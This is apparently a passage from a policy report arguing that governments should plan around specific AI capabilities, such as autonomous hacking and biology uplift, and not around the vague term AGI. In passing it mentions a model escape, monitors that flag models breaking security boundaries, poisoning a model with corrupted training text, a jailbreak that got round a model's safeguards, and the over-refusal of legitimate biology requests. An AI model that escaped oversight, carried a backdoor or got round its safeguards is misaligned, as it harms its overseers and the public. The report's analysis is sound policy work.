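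Stokes said at an online event in early September that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. This is the right question, but officials can't answer it using his definition. A preventive strike belongs to the phase in which China is about to reach AGI, and officials can't tell when China is close to something they might not be able to observe.

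Even CNAS's definitions would set different thresholds for AGI. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* requires expert performance, while Stokes requires only human-level performance. A system as good as a typical skilled adult would meet only Stokes's standard. That difference could determine whether a pilot takes off, though it doesn't matter to someone urging caution in a magazine.

### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

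*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives sabotage a larger role. Its central idea, as Mazarr describes it, is "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which each power watches its rivals' AI projects. If one makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, the others disable its project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a model's training or by destroying the equipment. Every power knows this in advance, so none makes the attempt.

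The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. The trigger then was a nuclear attack, which would have been unmistakable, whereas the trigger under MAIM is a rival's progress, which someone has to interpret. Mazarr objects that there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack".

Writers on the proposal describe the danger differently. Mazarr says a system could be superintelligent while only equaling humans at many of its thousands of functions. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the case for sabotage using a system that exceeds human capabilities "across all strategically important domains". A system that surpassed people at everything strategic except running a supply network would not meet Delaney's description. If Washington used one description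 and Beijing the other, an attack could seem unprovoked to one government when the other considered it overdue.

Errors are a problem even when both sides agree where the line is. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival runs 50 large AI projects over a decade and one of them is a bid for dominance. Suppose also that American intelligence has a 90 percent chance of detecting that project and a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm about each harmless one. On average, it would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so about 84 percent of its alarms would be false.

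A measure triggered by the arrival of AGI can work even if AGI is vaguely defined, as long as acting on a false alarm does little harm and is easy to undo. If the measure is only a meeting, a false alarm wastes an afternoon. Sabotage does more harm and is harder to undo. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned earlier that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

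A supporter of MAIM could replace the line with something observable, such as a data center's electricity use. Satellites and power records might reveal it, and both governments could agree on a threshold. But electricity use would be a poor guide to danger, because a huge data center may only be serving a chatbot to a billion customers, while a better algorithm might produce a dangerous system in a smaller one.

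Another option is to leave the line vague to keep a cautious rival well away from it. That can work when staying away is simple, as when a government orders its troops not to go near a border. AI development has no obvious stopping point, because companies in both countries improve their models every few months for commercial reasons.

MAIM also works only if progress is abrupt enough to recognize and slow enough to interrupt. If superintelligence emerges gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, there is no clearly right time to attack. If it emerges suddenly, for example because AI systems have taken over AI research, the decisive step might be over before foreign intelligence agencies noticed. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold could still appear and make leaders fear defeat, but so far he sees little sign that either Washington or Beijing expects one.

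### Can a vague goal justify any program?

Critics reply that a goal this loose can justify anything. Horowitz and Kahn warn Washington not to distort its policy "by dashing for something that might not exist". Critics can find plenty of evidence in the range of proposals. In January 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, called for "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project to beat China to AGI. Eric Schmidt, who founded the group, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* the same year, and a country that followed the memo's advice could easily become a target under that paper's proposal.

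Writers have used AGI to argue for a crash program, sabotage, air strikes, an understanding with Beijing and better-protected data centers. The critics are right that the term does nothing to narrow this list, but its vagueness isn't the only reason the list is long. In Two Moonshots, players also disagreed about whether arriving first would bring a lasting advantage and whether China or AI itself was the greater threat. A perfect definition of AGI would not have settled either disagreement. The term "national security" is no more precise, and governments have used it to justify both arms races and arms control.

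The possibility that AGI might not exist is also a better argument against racing to build it than against preparing for it as a form of insurance. People insure houses that will probably never burn down. Frelinger and Mueller are closer to the critics than to SCSP on this point, since they think a race to AGI would be a mistake.

One way to tell the cases apart is to cross out "AGI" and see whether a recommendation still makes sense. "Protect data centers and power plants from AI-assisted attack" still makes sense, because such attacks are already possible, and so does "open a channel with China on AI accidents." But "reach AGI before China" no longer has a goal, and "strike before China reaches AGI" no longer specifies when to strike. The critics' objection is decisive against proposals that fail this test but weak against those that pass.

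Supporters of the term might answer that nobody would have proposed some of the sensible measures without it. They are partly right. RAND ran its games because of the prospect of AGI, and the players in Two Moonshots asked for better technical understanding in government before any real crisis had shown the need. The term can help officials imagine something much more capable than today's AI, but they still have to say what it could do, to whom, and how they would know.

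CNAS published a report of that more specific kind, Daniel Remler's *Red Lines*, at about the same time as *Superpowers and AGI*. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) presents the two together. Remler assesses the capabilities, design choices and security flaws of China's most advanced AI systems. He argues that policymakers can respond effectively only if they stop asking who is ahead in a race and measure the risks the systems themselves pose.

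## How does planning by specific capability work?

Capability-specific planning starts with a harm a government wants to prevent and works back to the AI ability that would make the harm more likely. Planners then decide how much of that ability calls for action, how to test for it, who judges the result and what happens next. They can do this without using the term AGI.

### From a harm to a response

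Suppose a government is worried about AI-assisted attacks on its power grid. It can plan better around a specific scenario, such as one where a criminal group uses AI to cut off electricity to a city of a million people for three days in winter. Officials can estimate what that would cost and who would suffer. The term "AI-assisted cyberattack" is too loose to plan around because it covers everything from a stolen password to an act of war.

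Planners next need to know why the attack doesn't happen already. Plenty of criminals would like to extort money from a power company, and they can buy computers and stolen passwords cheaply. But they are short of people who can get through a well-defended network and understand the equipment behind it. An AI system that supplied this skill would remove the main obstacle, but one that only wrote more convincing scam emails would not, because criminals already write emails that work.

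The threshold sets the level of skill at which officials would act. For example, they might act if an AI system, given only a goal and standard software tools, can take over the controls in a realistic copy of a power company's network in at least two of ten attempts. The conditions matter as much as the success rate. A system that succeeds only with an expert's help is less worrying because the criminals lack experts.

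A success rate of 20 percent may seem low. But a group that attacks ten companies, with a 20 percent chance each time, has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ chance of getting into at least one of them, or about 89 percent. (This treats the attempts as independent. Companies that warned each other would bring the figure down.)

Officials can run the evaluation on a test range, a copy of the network with no outside connection. Because this is slow and expensive, they would start with cheaper tests, such as finding flaws in single programs, and send only the strongest systems to the range. A foreign company or spy agency won't hand over its system for testing, so analysts have to rely on indicators, such as break-ins that move faster than any human team could or a fall in the price criminals charge each other for access to company networks.

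The plan also has to name the office that decides whether a system has crossed the threshold. Testers, intelligence analysts and the people who warn power companies usually work for different agencies, and each may expect another to act. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, the government's lead on AI risks. In the grid example, CAISI could run the test and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could warn power companies.

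Finally, officials agree on the response in advance, while they have time to debate it. Within a day of a positive result, CISA would alert power companies, which would shut off nonessential remote connections and add control-room staff. The developer would let only vetted defenders use the model's hacking abilities. These restrictions also need an end point, such as the day the model fails the same test on a repaired network. Budget staff can price the test range and the extra shifts, and an auditor can later compare the date of the result with the date of the warning.

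### How a test result changes the odds

When a threshold is testable, officials can calculate how much new evidence should change their estimate. Suppose they think a new model has a 20 percent chance of having the dangerous ability. A quick test detects the ability in 80 percent of cases where it is present and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of cases where it is absent.

Out of 100 such models, 20 would have the ability, and 16 of those would test positive. Of the 80 without it, 8 would test positive by mistake. So 16 of the 24 positive results would be correct:

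(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67 percent

A negative result would lower the probability to about 5 percent. If a second, independent test of the same quality were also positive, the probability would rise from 67 to about 94 percent. Real tests are rarely fully independent, because a model that has seen similar questions in training may score above its actual ability on both.

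Officials can then match the response to the evidence. Suppose an attack would cost $1 billion. Extra monitoring costs $25 million and would prevent a quarter of that loss, so it is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 10 percent. Delaying the model's release costs $600 million and would prevent the other three quarters, so it is worthwhile only above 80 percent. At the starting estimate of 20 percent, officials should pay for the monitoring. They could drop the monitoring after a negative result, keep it after one positive result, and delay the release after two.

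Nobody can do this calculation for AGI while the term is undefined. Evaluators estimate a test's error rates by running it on systems whose ability they have established some other way, such as by having experts watch a full attack on the test range. For an "AGI test", they would have to sort past systems into AGI and non-AGI, and people disagree about where GPT-6 Astra belongs.

The error rates of real capability tests are also uncertain. Few AI systems have crossed a dangerous threshold, so evaluators have few known cases to check their tests against. They can improve their error estimates as they get more cases.

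### Planning without a named enemy

American defense planners worked out a similar method, called capabilities-based planning, before modern AI existed. During the 1990s the Pentagon sized its forces to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the standard enemies. Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, argued that planning around one or two detailed scenarios produces forces that may suit little else. A real war might come with less warning, fewer allies or an enemy who uses unexpected tactics. Davis wanted planners to vary all of these conditions and look for forces that did reasonably well across the range, on a limited budget.

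Donald Rumsfeld's Pentagon adopted capabilities-based planning in the Quadrennial Defense Review of September 2001. The review focused more on how an enemy might fight than on who the enemy might be or where a war might break out. About a week after it was published, the United States began bombing Afghanistan, which was not one of the two standard wars used in earlier planning.

For example, a planner preparing for a war with North Korea would work out how many ships and aircraft it takes to reinforce South Korea, where the United States already has bases and supplies. A capabilities-based planner would work out how quickly the military can move a brigade 8,000 kilometers, with and without a friendly port at the other end. That answer is still useful if the enemy turns out to be a country nobody had considered.

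Davis kept named enemies as test cases among many others, partly because a list of desirable abilities gives little guidance on how much of each is enough. The Pentagon's 2018 defense strategy moved back toward named rivals by putting China and Russia at the center of its planning.

Davis focused mainly on what American forces should be able to do, whereas capability-specific planning for AI deals with what a machine might do or help someone else do. His objection to relying on one scenario still applies, because a plan that takes effect when AGI arrives is built around a single event and offers little help if the dangers arrive separately.

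### The 2023 definition of a dangerous model

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought the idea into American AI policy. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a large, widely applicable model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples:

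- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks on many kinds of target by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using its dangerous abilities. That was sensible, because people often find ways around safeguards.

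Evaluators can learn much more from the examples than from "most cognitive tasks". The one about weapons, for instance, describes uplift, which researchers can measure by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. But the definition had no numbers for "high levels of performance" or "serious risk", and "could be easily modified" creates some of the same trouble as "with the potential" in the Rounds bill.

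The order defined the danger by ability but used computing power to decide which models companies had to report. It told the commerce secretary to set the technical conditions for reporting. Until then, companies had to report on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences. Their reports had to cover how they protected the model from theft and what happened when testers tried to draw out dangerous behavior.

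Computing power is a convenient measure because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) calls computing power a screen and not a definition of risk. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations, and a little further training can change what a finished model can do. De Mooy would use such a screen only alongside tests for dangerous abilities.

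President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. By then, companies had begun writing their own capability thresholds.

### OpenAI's thresholds and the release of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens with the company's mission to make AGI benefit humanity, but the term does not appear in any of its thresholds. OpenAI applied the second version, from April 2025, to GPT-6 Astra.

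OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if evaluators can measure it and it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be something nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI.

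Each area has a High and a Critical level. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development, and it must halt development until it has specified them.

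Even automated AI research, which is hard to measure, has a numerical threshold. OpenAI would rate this capability Critical if AI let the company achieve a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On September 1, after further benchmarks and expert assessments, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached it. OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), but planned to limit the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at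 first.

"Cannot rule out" is a low standard of proof, which suits controls that a company can later relax. Some of the response was specific. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that page OpenAI's safety, security and research staff when a model seems to have broken out of a critical security boundary. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

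However, OpenAI had not prepared all of this in advance. It worked out many of the new controls in the weeks around the first warning, while some Astra training continued, and it conceded that it needed to go beyond the existing framework. It paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, but that followed the July escape and can't be credited to the threshold. OpenAI also judges whether its own product is safe enough to sell, since its leaders make the final decision, with advice from an internal group and oversight by a board committee.

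None of these decisions required anyone to judge whether Astra was AGI. The cybersecurity finding led to limits on who could use the model and for what.

### The European code and the June 2026 order

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories must assess risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI does not track harmful manipulation under its own framework.

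For each risk, a company defines measurable tiers based mainly on what its model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond the model's current reach. The company must also estimate when it will build a model that passes the next tier. This forecast is much easier to check than Sam Altman's forecast of AGI, because the company has already specified what it will measure.

Under the code, companies define the tiers, so two signatories may set quite different thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the European code and a similar California law.

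The US government took the decision about thresholds away from companies in its executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorize compulsory licensing.

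The order therefore covers any model that does well enough on a secret test of hacking ability, regardless of its size, the computing power used to train it, or whether it counts as AGI. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would not be covered.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish the finished framework. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise developers to assess their own models' cyber abilities and arrange security clearances. That advice is reasonable, but developers can't tell how close their models are to the threshold if they aren't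 allowed to see it.

Some secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test would help developers train models to pass it or help attackers learn what defenders fear. De Mooy points to export controls as a compromise. They have long used public limits, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She wants officials to publish which kinds of ability bring a model under review and what standard of evidence they use.

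The government has also taken steps that the order does not describe. De Mooy recounts that within weeks of the order's signing, an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved organizations for two weeks. She proposes a time limit for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. In 2025, CNAS suggested that agencies also plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate.

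| | OpenAI's framework | EU code | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves AI | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Cyberattacks |
| Who sets the threshold | OpenAI | Each company | The government |
| Who decides whether a model has crossed it | OpenAI's leaders | The company, under EU supervision | The NSA director |
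| Main response | Safeguards before release, or during development at the Critical level | Safeguards the company has set out in advance | Voluntary early access for the government |
| Is the threshold public? | Yes | Companies may publish only a summary | No |

Other parts of the June order need no threshold because they are useful whichever model an attacker has. They set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. They also direct CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools.

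### How narrow should a category be?

A named ability is easier to assign to an office than AGI is, because some officials already work on the harm it could cause. Congress applied this principle to the Pentagon's own AI in Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). By January 1, 2027, the defense secretary must designate "functional leads" for different AI applications, based partly on their expertise and ability to set standards. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads on business systems. A central team decides how thoroughly to assess a model based on the risk of its intended use, so software that sorts leave requests need not undergo the same tests as software that recommends targets. The secretary must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each stage.

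In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) would divide the subject in much the same way. They argue that even "military AI" is too broad a category, because it includes systems that have little in common. Some fuse satellite and radar data for intelligence analysts. Others recommend targets, guide a weapon over its last few kilometers or control a swarm of drones. Another system, GAMECHANGER, helps Pentagon staff search the department's policies. An objection to software that picks targets may not apply to software that searches policies. Wood and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to name the system they mean and what people will use it for.

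This advice suits a military that is buying software, because the buyer knows the intended use. Even then, the intended use doesn't reveal every danger. Wood and colleagues warn that someone could plant corrupted text on the internet to create a hidden weakness in a language model that a military might then install for routine office work. They cite research in which as few as 250 corrupted samples compromised a system.

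The advice is less helpful against an outside threat. A general model such as Astra can draft a memo, search regulations and break into a network, and an attacker won't say which of these they will use it for. Planners therefore have to work from what the model can do.

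## What has capability tracking shown in cyber, biology and autonomy?

Cyber ability is the easiest of the three to track because a break-in either works or fails, and evaluators can stage one on a network that nobody depends on. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds such networks, called cyber ranges. In one, The Last Ones, an attacker needs 32 steps to take over a small, weakly defended company network. No model had completed all 32 until April 2026.

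### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, was the first to do so. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic withheld the model from the general public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to organizations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation so they could repair widely used software before attackers had a comparable tool (Anthropic, 2026).

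The plan relied on Anthropic's estimate that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. Twenty-three days after the announcement, on April 30, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

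Ten attempts are too few to rank two models that close together. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also became the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and raises GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones slightly, to 3 of 10.

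In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It separated two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and building an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of that flaw.

The review combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit building, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. People who saw little difference between the two models had often looked at the early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

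The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Disclosures of serious flaws by 21 organizations rose after the announcement, to 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and people who search harder find more flaws even with the same tool. The volunteers who maintain curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

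This distinction affects what a government should pay for. If AI mainly helps attackers exploit newly published flaws faster, hospitals and utilities need help installing patches within days. If it mainly finds new flaws, the money should go into searching important software for them before attackers do.

Planners could have started before April. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that models showed sophisticated cyber abilities throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 brought a notable jump in February 2026. AISI's measurements also showed progress speeding up. The institute estimates how long cyber tasks would take a human expert and finds the longest tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated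 doubling time to 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

The April announcement warned software makers early enough to be useful, since they began repairing flaws at once. Its forecast of when rivals would catch up was somewhat too optimistic. Less than five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which appears to be well ahead of Mythos Preview.

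### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released its next model in two forms on June 9. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 went to trusted Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

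The department's letter gave no specific details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The concern was about hacking and came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

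Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave users nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it has some outside support. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Commerce Department never published a technical case that outsiders could compare with her assessment.

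Some observers suspected politics. President Trump had told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms the Pentagon wanted, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed the company, arguing that a government will eventually believe a firm that describes its product as a munition in every press release. Kahn quotes both men, neither of whom had inside knowledge of the decision.

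No agreed threshold existed to settle the argument. The June 2 executive order had given agencies 60 days to choose one for cyber abilities, and the Commerce Department acted on the tenth day. Officials had named a specific ability, as critics of AGI recommend, but had not said what level of it was too high or how they would compare Fable 5 with models already on sale.

The order was also poorly suited to the problem. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so a rule based on nationality would have left much of the danger in place even if Anthropic had been able to apply it. The order took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to repair software, and some American organizations got it back only after the government approved this on June 26.

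The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that a product reaches someone who isn't supposed to have it. The phrase doesn't specify which ability worried the department or what result would have satisfied it.

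The order was easy to undo, but it disrupted a product with a huge number of users. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon finding would score very low for added ability. With an agreed scale, the government could have disputed that score in public or let the model stay on sale.

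### A harder range and the attacks that followed

After Mythos Preview, AISI spent five months building a range that it expected to challenge models for some time. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had deliberately left a weak route through its earlier ranges, but this time it left none, so a model had to discover its own way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two models succeeded in every run they completed. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) give the details:

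| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The observed success rate rose from zero to 100 percent in one generation of models, and the next version cut the cost by about 60 percent. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 74 percent, but that would still be enough for an attacker who can try again for $168.

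AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers could not expect the same help. The range had automated defenses, but no security staff were watching for intruders. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But AISI calls the results a floor, because bigger budgets, better software around the model or a human guide might have improved them. The test supports the claim that these models can move through a well-protected network. It is weaker evidence that they can break in from outside, and it provides no evidence on whether they can avoid detection by a trained team.

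Another evaluation shows a smaller jump. The security testing company Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra challenges based on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, called Elite. Irregular's results show that some targets still stopped Astra, which an official who read only AISI's result might not realize.

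OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September after experts watched it find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combine them into working attacks. These are the kind of target named in OpenAI's written threshold. AISI's result, published three months later, supports the rating, according to Thesis9. This is the clearest success for capability thresholds so far, because OpenAI published the standard before Astra existed, applied it before release, and got broadly the same answer as a government laboratory.

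Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the design of Zero Energy, responded the same day. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in the most advanced models changes every organization's risk calculation.

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had given a general warning in June that AI would transform cyber operations within months. For a while, defenders seemed to benefit more than attackers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on September 22 that software makers had released fixes at record rates since the warning, with no comparable rise in attacks.

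On November 24, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The June alert had therefore given organizations about three months. Officials were slower to recognize the attacks than to warn of them. On November 3, when the rise was apparently already under way, experts had not yet observed an increase in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

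These attacks didn't depend on the abilities that had led Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict their models. According to the NCSC, attackers were exploiting weaknesses that defenders already knew about, using either cheap, capable models that anyone can download or illegally resold access to other models. AI made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A planner who tracked only whether models could invent new attacks on hardened targets would miss this change, and would need another indicator, such as the cost of attacking a thousand poorly maintained networks.

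Restricting the best models also delays the spread of their capabilities by less than it used to. In 2025, downloadable models were six to ten months behind the leading ones on AISI's cyber tests. AISI has since measured a narrower gap, though it cautions that this doesn't show how soon downloadable models will make the same jump as Mythos Preview.

### Biology

Nobody can safely stage a biological attack, so researchers measure uplift on substitute tasks, and the results depend heavily on which tasks they choose.

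OpenAI published an early trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Graders scored the accuracy of the participants' written answers out of 10. The average score was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

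Later models helped much more with this kind of work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer. The novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.6 to 6.9). The researchers had scores from experts using only the internet for four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

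Laboratory results were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory procedures between June and August 2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and in a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the improvement was about 1.4 times. But the interval around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest disadvantage to a large benefit.

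The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect on the full sequence. Researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting whether AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. The results still show that high scores on desk-based tests are a poor substitute for evidence from a laboratory, where people have to handle materials correctly and notice their own mistakes.

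AI companies had made their decisions before this evidence existed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against theft and filters on requests related to biological and chemical weapons. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, though it had not established this. One reason was a small trial in which people wrote plans related to biological weapons. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, also as a precaution and without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

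Given the laboratory trial's results, both companies may have acted earlier than they needed to. If so, some legitimate biologists would have had requests refused unnecessarily, which is a small harm compared with the lives at stake. But "cannot rule out" becomes less useful as a standard once every new model meets it, because officials then can't use it to tell which new models deserve more attention than earlier ones.

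It is hard to say whether the warning came in time, because outsiders see no attack whether a safeguard prevented one or was never needed. The results of the experiment that could have guided Anthropic's decision certainly came late, about nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4, when newer models had replaced those it tested.

### How long a task can AI complete?

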